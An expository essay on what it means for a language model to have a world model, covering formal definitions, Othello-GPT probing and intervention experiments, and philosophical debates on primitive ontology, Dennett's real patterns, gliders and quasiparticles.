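# Attributing world models to language models: representation, ontology and the intentional stance

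## What it means to say a language model has a world model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A world model is a structure in such a network, or one that people attribute to it, that represents the state of some domain or how that state changes. For example, it might represent the positions of discs on a game board or which room each character in a story is in. Attributing a world model to a network can be a mistake, and researchers who often make such attributions disagree about what would make one true.

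Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. In the late 1960s, programmers wrote such a model by hand for SHRDLU, a system that answered questions about blocks on a table. Hand-written models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Large language models revived the debate because they do things that seem to require a world model, though nobody writes one into them. Researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever concluded that the networks must contain a small-scale model somewhere. Their opponents think the networks hold "bags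 of heuristics", large numbers of separate rules of thumb that give good answers without forming a coherent picture.

The disagreement over whether language models have world models is partly about what the term means. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several definitions from the AI literature and finds no agreed one. One defines a world model as "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". Another adds that the representations must preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as an agent's tasks require. An experimenter could not test a network against either definition as it stands.

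### From text to activations to probabilities

Any test has to start from what is physically there in the network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the GPT-type design that most language models share. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the network looks up a learned list of d numbers, the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule at any one token position is

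h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output,

where h(ℓ) is the list of d numbers after layer ℓ. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head scores how well the current position matches itself and every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of the lists at those positions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix, passes each number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, with p(k) = exp(z(k))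 / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a given input. Its parameters, or weights, are set during training and then stay the same for every input. So if a network keeps track of the board in a particular game, that record must be in its activations, and anything it has learned about how boards change in general must be in its weights.

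Activations in a language model's middle layers are not in a form that its final matrix can use. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a small correction for each layer of eight open models, then applied each model's own last step to the corrected activations. In the earliest layers, the token that the model would eventually favour was already the top candidate, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, at about 20% of positions. Without the correction, the same step recovered almost nothing until the last few layers. What an investigator finds in a layer therefore depends a good deal on the readout, and any useful definition of a world model has to take this into account.

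### States and transitions

People use "world model" to mean two different things, often without distinguishing them: a state model, which represents how things are now, and a transition model, which represents how they will be after something happens. In robotics and reinforcement learning, the term usually means a transition model. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives its standard form as a conditional distribution, p(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. Working out s from camera images or a list of past events is a separate task, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls state estimation.

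Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a finer scale, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. The lowest level is a lookup table of stored answers. A map is better because a person can use it to find which planet is nearest the Sun, but it doesn't show where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show that. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. A network could have something like the map without anything like the simulator, so evidence for a state model is not by itself evidence for a transition model.

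Every language model is also a world model in a trivial sense, which *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This meets the formal requirements, and the transition function is always right. But it is also right for a network with random weights, because appending a token involves no prediction. What the network has learned affects only which token it chooses. Attributing a world model to a language model is therefore interesting only if the world is something other than the text itself.

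### Carriers and contents

In machine learning, "representation" often means any intermediate activation, and Ferrando and colleagues say they use the two terms interchangeably. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.

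A representation in this sense has a carrier (philosophers say "vehicle") and a content. On a paper map, the printed lines are the carrier and the terrain is the content. In a network, the carrier might be one neuron's activation or a direction in the space of activations, and the content might be the colour of a disc on a certain square. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how well-known interpretability papers blur this distinction by using "feature" for a piece of the network in one sentence and for a dog's ear in the next. The confusion matters because testing whether a network represents the board at all takes different experiments from finding which of its activations represent it, and answering one question does not settle the other.

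Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding's example shows why the third criterion is needed. Suppose a network judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the network represents parts of speech and in this case represents the wrong one.

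Correlation alone cannot deliver that. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for things that are on the right, but their visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so a measure of statistical dependence does not detect the error. The review also explains why researchers commonly prefer information that a linear function can extract. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing. When a weighted sum of activations is enough to extract the information, later stages of the system could plausibly extract it too. Harding's criterion of use, however, concerns whether they actually use it.

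### A definition that experiments can test

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) formalizes these ideas mathematically, using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. It covers only state models and leaves the effects of actions to later work.

Let W be the real living room in all its detail. A camera, which is a function α from W to a space of inputs X, produces an image of the room. A neural network f turns the image into signals for the robot's motors, in a space of outputs Y. We can split the network somewhere in the middle, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁. The first part, f₁, turns the image into activations Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into motor signals. Finally, let M be the robot's position on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room.

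There are two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. A person could look at the room and mark where the robot is, which is a function φ₁ from W to M. Or one could take the camera image, run the network as far as the cut, and apply a readout g from Z to M. The activations contain the world model M if the two always agree:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

This condition is too easy to satisfy, because with any g, one can define φ₁ as the output of the chain, and every network then contains a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions that the investigator fixes beforehand. The usual class for g is linear functions; a stricter choice is the value of a single neuron, and a looser one is a small network with a limited number of units. A very complicated g might compute the result itself, so its success would show little about f. When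 the world is a real room rather than a piece of mathematics, they settle for a φ₁ that a person can describe or a human labeller can compute, and they concede that this class is vague.

When this is applied to a transformer language model, the cut must include the activations at every token position in a given layer, after the layer's additions to the residual stream, or information will bypass it. The equations will also hold only approximately. A good but imperfect fit may mean that the network combines a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect is true of many networks.

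The definition deliberately concerns the inside of the network. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly using a table of all possible move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Some researchers disagree and define world models by performance.

### What the further conditions rule out

Even when the functions are simple, some uninteresting cases satisfy the basic equation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions that exclude these cases and give fixed meanings to words that people otherwise use loosely.

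A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could have read it straight off the input. In symbols, there is no simple h from X to M with h = g ∘ f₁. Suppose the vacuum's camera hangs from the ceiling and sees the robot as one bright dot on a black floor. A weighted sum of the pixels then gives the robot's position, so finding that position in Z shows only that f₁ preserved it. Such cases can be hard to spot in real data. For example, counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of social relations and geography. A theorem of Floris Takens gives another example. If a smooth system has n dimensions and we observe a single number from it at each step, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive observations already contains a smoothly deformed copy of the full hidden state. A researcher who found that copy in a network's middle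 layers might credit the network with working out the hidden state, when storing recent observations would have been enough. One safeguard is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a readout of the same kind still works.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output: there is no simple h from Y to M with h ∘ f₂ = g. This excludes tasks that ask for the model outright. If engineers had trained the vacuum's network to report its own coordinates, it would be no surprise to find coordinates one layer earlier. (Elsewhere in AI "emergent" often describes an ability that appears suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

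So far nothing guarantees that the rest of the network makes any use of M. The activations might divide into two blocks, with the floor plan in one while f₂ takes its input entirely from the other. With thousands of activations to choose from, some linear function will pick out some simple fact about the world that plays no part in the computation. Hence the condition that the model be *causal*. Choose an aspect A of the output, such as whether the robot turns left, and let k be the function that extracts it from the motor signals. The model is causal with respect to A if there is a function φ₂ from M to A such that

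φ₂ ∘ g = k ∘ f₂.

Position on the floor plan then predicts whether the robot turns. The aspect has to vary, because if the robot never turned, any M would satisfy the condition.

The equation also has to hold for activations that no real input produces. Suppose the network stores the robot's position in two places, and g reads one while f₂ depends on the other. The equation holds on ordinary images because the copies match, but it fails if researchers change only the copy that g reads. This is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing outside the normal range of activations, and why so much of the experimental work consists of interventions, in which researchers alter activations partway through a computation and observe the output. Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked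 the reviewer's sentiment. Holding that neuron at one made the tone of the network's continuations positive, and holding it at zero made it negative, though the neuron did not determine which character came next.

If M determines the entire output, so that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂, the model is *causally complete*. The sentiment neuron doesn't meet this condition, but a network trained to do modular addition might. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a causally complete world model inside ChatGPT.

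The last term, *local*, loosens the definition by requiring a model to satisfy the equations only for some part W′ of the world, for example when the text describes objects in a certain kind of puzzle. This restriction keeps investigators from concluding, from evidence in one domain, that a network has a world model for all its inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If they are right, anyone asking whether a chatbot has a world model should specify what the model is of and which inputs it covers.

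### Othello-GPT

Most of the argument about learned world models has centred on one small network and the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line, in any direction, between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the enclosed discs to their own colour. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

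Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-type network only on lists of Othello moves and called it Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc; the four centre squares are full from the start. The network has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and 512 numbers at each token position. They trained one version on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves generated by a program. The only task was to predict the next move in the list. The network was not given the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that square C4 is next to B4. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that, unlike AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained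 to play board games well, Othello-GPT was not trained to win.

Othello is a useful test case because the list of moves leaves out much of the state of the board. If Black opens at C5, that move encloses the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. If White answers at C6, the diagonal from C6 to E4 encloses D5 again, and it turns back to white. D5 has now changed colour twice, though it has no token. Working out which moves are legal next requires knowing the colours of the discs. A short program can compute these, so researchers can compare what they find in the network with the true board.

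In the terms of the definition, W is the game, X the list of moves, Y the 60 scores for the next move, and M the board, with each square black, white or empty. Recovering whether a square is occupied does not satisfy the condition that a model be learned, because an outer square holds a disc exactly when its name has appeared in the list, and a linear function of the input can register that. The real test is whether the colour of the discs can be recovered. Board positions are also only states, so a network might represent the board accurately without having any separable component that corresponds to the rule for flipping.

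A GPT of Othello-GPT's shape has only about 25 million parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and a residual stream that the designers widened into several parallel channels. Whatever holds for Othello-GPT has to be shown again for the larger model, where nobody can write down the true state of the world.

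### Where M would have to be

The diagram doesn't require M to be a part of the network. The network's parts are weights, heads, neurons and activations, while g, a function chosen by a researcher, computes the board from them. How close M comes to being a part depends on which readouts are allowed. If g may only select single neurons, a successful readout identifies a component. If g may be any linear function, it identifies a direction in activation space, which many neurons share. If g may be a small neural network, it may not identify anything that can be singled out in the model.

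People who agree about every experiment can therefore still disagree about whether a network has a world model. Some hold that it has one only if M, or a carrier for it, is among the basic parts of the network's computation, which philosophers of physics would call its primitive ontology. Others hold that a network has a model of a board if describing it in terms of a board predicts and explains what it does better than the alternatives, whatever its parts turn out to be. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which one predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, is a view of this second kind. Williams and colleagues lean towards the second view when they criticise the search for a single true decomposition of a network. The tools that split activations into features yield more and finer features or fewer and coarser ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and Williams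 and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

These views differ on what would refute the claim that a language model has a world model. Suppose researchers search Othello-GPT, or a far larger model, and find no distinct structure that represents M, only overlapping fragments spread over many layers. If a world model must be a basic part of the network, the claim has failed. If predictive success is enough to justify the claim, it survives this result and fails only when predictions made with M go wrong or a simpler description predicts just as well.

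## Basic parts or useful descriptions: the argument from physical theory

The demand that a world model be among a network's basic parts has a counterpart in the philosophy of quantum mechanics. Physicists use the theory's central mathematical object, the wave function, to calculate how likely each measurement result is. For N particles, it is a function on a space of 3N dimensions, in which each point represents one arrangement of all the particles. Physicists can do these calculations without stating what a table or a measuring instrument consists of. *On the Common Structure of Bohmian Mechanics and the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber Theory* (Allori, Goldstein and colleagues, 2007) argues that a physical theory should include variables that describe matter in space and time, which it calls the theory's primitive ontology. It connects the idea with John Bell's phrase "local beables", which *Paradoxes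 and Primitive Ontology in Collapse Theories of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) explains as variables for something real (a beable) at a particular point of space-time (hence local).

Different theories fill this role with different things. Bohmian mechanics has particles, which always have positions, and a wave function that determines how they move. The theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber (GRW) has no particles. Its wave function evolves smoothly most of the time, but at random moments it collapses around a random point. In one version of GRW, matter is a continuous density that fills space. In another, matter consists of "flashes", one at the place and time of each collapse. Bell described a piece of matter in this version as "a galaxy of such events". Each degree of freedom collapses about once in 10¹⁵ seconds, so an object with 10²³ of them produces about 10⁸ flashes a second, which is enough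 to form the shape of a chair.

According to Allori and colleagues, the two versions of GRW are empirically equivalent, so a physicist who prefers one must have a reason other than predictive success. The view also allows for real things that are not primitive. *Paradoxes and Primitive Ontology* counts the Bohmian wave function as one of these, and nobody in this debate denies that chairs exist. A chair is many flashes or particles in a suitable arrangement.

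The basic items in a neural network are weights, activations and the arithmetic that connects them. Nobody disputes this, because engineers chose them, and a board is not among them. If only these items were real, no network could have a world model, and by the same reasoning there would be no chairs. Anyone who wants world models to be basic parts must therefore mean something weaker, perhaps that we should be able to state which parts make up the model, as we can state which flashes make up a chair. The important question is then how simple that statement has to be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg faced this question when they restricted the functions that may serve as readouts.

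### Real patterns

On the rival view, a thing can belong in our ontology because it is useful. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), the best-known statement of this view, is about whether beliefs exist but begins with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking a body apart. Dennett compares it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the centre of gravity is useful, because physicists can use it to predict a body's motion. Networks contain an enormous number of quantities like the lost sock centre, since every weighted sum of activations is well defined and nearly all of them are useless.

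Dennett uses data compression to make the idea of a pattern more exact. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can be sent by listing the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits and works for any such picture. If the picture shows regular vertical bars, a much shorter message is enough, such as "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, and so on". If a few dots are wrong, the sender can add a list of exceptions and the message is still short. As the noise increases, the list grows until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

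Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, puts the trade-off into a formula from statistics. The total description length of data D under a model M is

TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the number of further bits needed to correct its mistakes. Gładziejewski applies it to the string 0110111001101110, charging one bit per mistake and ignoring the cost of the word "repeat". Repeating 01 eight times costs 2 bits plus 10 for mistakes, or 12. Repeating 01101111 twice costs 8 plus 2, or 10. Copying the string out costs 16. Of these three the second is best, but the string also happens to be exactly 01101110 twice over, which costs only 8. The example thus illustrates a general risk. A description can beat the full list, and so capture a real pattern, while a better one goes unnoticed.

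### The glider

Dennett's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and each have eight neighbours. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is at the next step, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. These rules are the grid's entire physics. A glider is a group of five on cells that goes through the following cycle, with rows counted downwards from the top.

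| Step | Cells that are on (row, column) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2) (2,3) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1) (2,3) (3,2) (3,3) (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3) (3,1) (3,3) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) |

At step 4 the original shape is back, one row lower and one column to the right. The glider repeats this move every four steps, so after 400 steps it will be 100 rows lower and 100 columns to the right. Someone who ignored gliders and applied the rule to every cell of a 200 by 200 grid would need 40,000 × 400 = 16 million updates to get the same answer.

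A programmer could reduce that number to 25 × 400 = 10,000 updates by updating only a five-by-five window around the live cells. But the window has to move with the live cells, so the programmer is already tracking the glider.

At the level of cells, nothing moves; cells only turn on and off. Describing gliders adds objects that persist and travel, although Runestone Academy's *Realism* points out that they don't consist of the same cells from one moment to the next. The textbook chapter replies that hurricanes are also patterns, in their case of air flow, and people give them names.

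The short calculation works only while the glider's path is clear. If the glider hits stray live cells, it may break up, and predicting what happens next requires going back to the rule for cells. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides possible disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those it survives, and works out how the glider changes under each of the ones it survives. An investigator can therefore discover the limits of a description in terms of gliders.

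### Quasiparticles

In *Everett and Structure*, Wallace (2002) applies Dennett's idea to physics to defend the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function never collapses and describes many worlds. Critics such as Adrian Kent had objected that worlds do not appear in the theory's axioms, so its defenders must either add them to the axioms or give them up. Wallace calls this a false choice, because tigers do not appear in the axioms of any physical theory either. Predicting a tiger's hunting from its atoms would mean solving something like 10³⁵ equations, and the solution would not explain why the tiger eats deer. Zoology can both predict and explain the hunting, with occasional mistakes. Wallace proposes a rule he calls Dennett's criterion: large-scale objects are patterns, and whether such a pattern is real depends on the usefulness of theories that include it,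 above all for explanation and reliable prediction.

The rule has to include usefulness because almost any arrangement of atoms is a pattern of some sort, as Wallace notes in *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011). James Ladyman and Don Ross took the idea further in 2007, arguing that to exist is to be a real pattern, and that this holds for the objects of physics as well as those of the other sciences.

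Wallace takes quasiparticles as his example from within physics. When the atoms of a crystal vibrate together, physicists could in principle describe the motion of each atom and its quantum entanglement with the others. In practice they describe the vibration as a collection of phonons, which behave in most respects like particles. Experimenters can create phonons, scatter neutrons off them and in some cases time their flight across the crystal. Wallace argues that physicists have no better evidence than this for ordinary particles, so it would be absurd to accept that ordinary particles exist but deny that phonons do.

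But phonons decay, and the description is useful only if they decay slowly compared with whatever the physicist is measuring, such as their time of flight. If they decay at a constant rate with an average lifetime τ, a fraction e^(−t/τ) survives a flight of duration t. When the flight takes a tenth of the average lifetime, about 90 percent arrive, and it makes sense to speak of particles crossing the crystal. When it takes ten lifetimes, only about one in 22,000 arrives, and it is more useful to describe the atoms instead. There is no exact ratio of flight time to lifetime at which phonons cease to exist. Wallace compares this boundary to the one between a valley and a mountain, which is also vague but doesn't make anyone doubt that mountains exist.

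*Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across several sciences, reports that Axel Gelfert considers quasiparticles an illusion and uses them as a counterexample to Ian Hacking's test for whether unobservable things exist, "If you can spray them, they exist." Brigitte Falkenburg answers that a quasiparticle is as real as a share price, because neither is a material thing but both exist in a way that Pegasus doesn't.

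The lifetime condition for phonons is an example of a more general requirement. Beim Graben (2018) argues in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* that the laws of a lower level are necessary but not sufficient for a higher-level description, which also requires a stability condition. Temperature, for instance, requires thermal equilibrium. Attributing a world model to a network should require a similar condition. If a readout recovers the board from one layer, but the information it reads degrades before any later layer can use it, the board description fails this condition, as a phonon description does when the phonon decays halfway across the crystal.

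### The argument for networks

Applied to networks, the argument can take the following form.

1. Something that is not among a system's basic parts is nevertheless real if a theory that includes it predicts and explains the system's behaviour well, at a much lower cost than a part-by-part account.
2. This is true of any kind of system, including one whose basic parts are weights and activations.
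3. For a certain network and a certain range of inputs, a theory that includes a model M of some domain predicts and explains the network's behaviour well and cheaply.
4. The theory succeeds because it treats a state of the network as standing for a state of the domain, so that a mistake in the first explains a mistake in the output.
5. Therefore the network has the world model M for that range of inputs, whether or not M is one of its parts.

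Premise 1 is Dennett's criterion, and someone who insists on basic parts will reject it. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. Premise 4 is needed because gliders and phonons meet Dennett's criterion without representing anything, so premises 1 to 3 alone would show only that M is a real pattern in the network. Dennett gives an example of what else a theory may explain. Sailors off the coast of Maine do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately.

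Using a board to predict Othello-GPT's output could reduce the computation by about as much as in the glider example. The network performs roughly 25 million multiplications for each move in the list. A program that keeps track of a board can find the legal moves by checking at most 60 squares in eight directions, or 480 lines. If the network gives legal moves higher probabilities than illegal ones, the program can predict which moves will get the higher probabilities, but not what each probability will be.

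That prediction could be right even if the network contained nothing like a board, since it would be equally accurate for a lookup table of all possible games. Gładziejewski observes that a pattern is always a pattern in something. Here, that could be the record of inputs and outputs, or that record together with the activations in between. Finding the board in the outputs is enough to say that the network plays legal Othello. Attributing a world model, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, also requires finding the board in the activations.

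Linguists and philosophers have recently argued over the same point. In an earlier article, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald proposed that the structures of linguistic theory are real patterns, both in human minds and in language models, even if no single circuit implements them. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman had asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They had also objected to the comparison with the Game of Life, because complicated patterns in Life arise from a simple rule, whereas Futrell and Mahowald have a tidy theory of a messy mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the gliders in Life, since beliefs too are useful for prediction and rest on something very complicated.

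This answer deals with the direction of the comparison but not with an important difference between the two cases. Anyone can derive the glider's speed from the rule for cells, as in the table above, and so explain why the pattern holds and when it will stop. Nobody can yet derive a rule of grammar from a language model's weights in this way, so only testing can give us confidence that the rule will hold for new sentences. The comparison with beliefs also doesn't settle where the patterns are. A grammatical regularity in a model's output might come from the text people wrote, while the model itself is organised quite differently inside. Futrell and Mahowald would use interventions on the network to find out, though they expect less clear-cut results than another commentator, Raphaël Millière, does. They also warn that an overly flexible method of analysis can find structure that isn't there.

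### Two meanings of "the model's ontology"

The phrase "the model's ontology", often used in discussions of these questions, has two meanings. It can mean the categories into which the network divides its domain. For example, Othello-GPT might sort discs into black and white, or into the current player's and the opponent's. The phrase can also mean the items in our theory of the network, such as attention heads, features and circuits.

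In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that each network has its own Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective. In biology, an animal's Umwelt is the world as that animal perceives it, limited by its senses and needs. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red. A network that learns to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one that learns to find tumours, and neither has a better model of the world in any absolute sense. Bosch and colleagues point to systematic differences between systems. For example, many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. They contrast their view with the idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on a single correct representation of reality, which would make such differences mere errors.

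The items in our theory of a network depend on us as well as on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this point about sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split activations into features. The method learns features from data, but whoever uses it has already assumed that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at a time. They also allow that a network may use concepts that people lack, and perhaps some that people could never grasp.

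The two ontologies can therefore differ. Suppose that researchers find a direction that predicts a network's output very well and label it "edge of the board", after the inputs that activate it most. By Dennett's criterion, they are justified in including the direction in their theory. This doesn't show that the network has a category of edges, because the direction might track how many neighbouring squares are occupied, which in ordinary games correlates with being near an edge. Further successful predictions on ordinary games can't settle which property the direction tracks, so the researchers need to test inputs on which the two properties differ.

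### The no-miracles argument

Our success in predicting a network is also different from the network's success in predicting the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same argument for both, the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories correctly predict things that nobody had observed when the theories were proposed. If the theories were far from the truth, this would be a miracle. So our best theories are probably close to the truth, and the things they posit probably exist.

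Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to networks instead of theories. Networks that generalise well accurately predict data they have never encountered, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's three criteria when researchers intervene on them, the explanation is probably close to what the network computes. They conclude that people should be realists about features, which they understand as the variables of the network's computation.

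These two conclusions rest on separate evidence. A language model might predict text very well even if every theory of its internals fails, and a researcher could perfectly predict a broken network that answers "the" to everything. A model's success at predicting text is therefore not evidence for any particular attribution. At most, it supports the claim that the network has somehow captured regularities in the text, which a large collection of rules of thumb might also do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

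It is stronger as an argument about our explanations, but its strength depends on how many of the candidate explanations are wrong. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is roughly right, that a right one always passes the test, and that a wrong one passes 5 percent of the time. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones will pass, so a candidate that passes has only about a 17 percent chance of being right. Critics of the no-miracles argument call neglecting this calculation the base-rate fallacy, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a later Bayesian version of the argument that avoids it. Interpretability researchers face this risk in practice because they can search through thousands of candidate features and circuits. With a much stricter test, which only one wrong explanation in 10,000 passed, the chance would rise to about 99 percent.

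An instrumentalist can accept all the successful predictions without concluding that features are real. To an instrumentalist, "feature" is a device for organising results, and asking whether the network really contains the feature adds nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, defining mechanistic explanations as ones whose components are real. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (Echenique-Robba, 2014) takes a position in between. It treats belief in electrons as a working hypothesis that nobody can prove but that the theory's success justifies, and argues that such commitments affect what scientists do next. For example, physicists who believed atoms were real used them to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of microscopic particles in water. Similarly, believing that a feature is real could give researchers a reason to look for it with unrelated methods and on unfamiliar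 inputs. If they keep finding it, instrumentalism becomes harder to defend.

### Objections

Quasiparticles and gliders are a better comparison for a network's features than subatomic particles are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles that researchers must discover, which invites the objection that nobody needs to posit anything in a network. Physicists posited atoms because they could not see them, but we know every weight in a network and can compute every output exactly. Gliders are useful even though the complete rule of the Game of Life fits into a few lines and every cell is visible. Beim Graben discusses a thought experiment of Dennett's in which Martians can predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. Dennett maintains that if the Martians saw only particles, they would miss patterns that are objectively there.

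Even so, the objection is stronger for networks than for tigers, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a network on a given input and read off the output, while nobody can solve 10³⁵ equations. For predicting a single output, a world model may save very little work. It is more useful for questions that nobody can settle by running the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of ten tokens, so a claim about how the network behaves on all inputs of some kind has to rest on a more general description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that a complete trace of a network's arithmetic is a formal proof that it gives the output it does, but is nearly always a bad explanation because it is so long.

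Another worry is that usefulness depends on who is making the predictions. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) uses pictures like Dennett's, in which a large checkerboard is more or less visible among small black and white squares. Whether the checkerboard counts as real depends on how much error one will accept, and a fundamental theory, which allows none, would not include it. *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) objects that Wallace's approach leaves ordinary objects somewhere between reality and fiction. This would not much trouble Dennett, who described his position as a "mild realism" and left others to decide whether it is realism at all.

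Gładziejewski's distinction between two aspects of usefulness answers part of this worry. How far a given description compresses the data, and with what errors, is a mathematical fact. Which balance of brevity, accuracy and effort is best depends on the predictor's purposes and abilities. So once someone has fixed the range of inputs and the acceptable error, it is no longer up to them whether a board description of Othello-GPT meets the standard. But "this network has a world model" is then incomplete unless it specifies those inputs and that error, much as "this road is passable" is incomplete without mention of the vehicle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob making a similar point, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

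The hardest case is two useful descriptions that conflict. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich. Dennett thinks that two observers like these may disagree about which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes either of them right. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because Jones and Brown make different predictions and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong.

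Both situations can arise with networks. Describing Othello discs as black and white, or as belonging to the player about to move and the opponent, is like choosing a temperature scale, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. Descriptions of a network as using a board or a large set of rules of thumb can't be translated into each other this way. Their predictions may agree on nearly every game in a test set but differ on rare positions, where a defender of either description can attribute its failures to noise.

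It helps here that we know all of a network's parts. Physicists have no experiment that would distinguish a GRW world of flashes from a GRW world of continuous matter. But two descriptions of Othello-GPT that agree on every ordinary game may still differ about what the network will do when its activations are changed so that one disc has the other colour, and experimenters can make that change. If the descriptions agreed on all such changes too, someone who wants a primitive ontology could still ask which one describes how the parts actually make up the model, though Dennett would see no need for a further answer.

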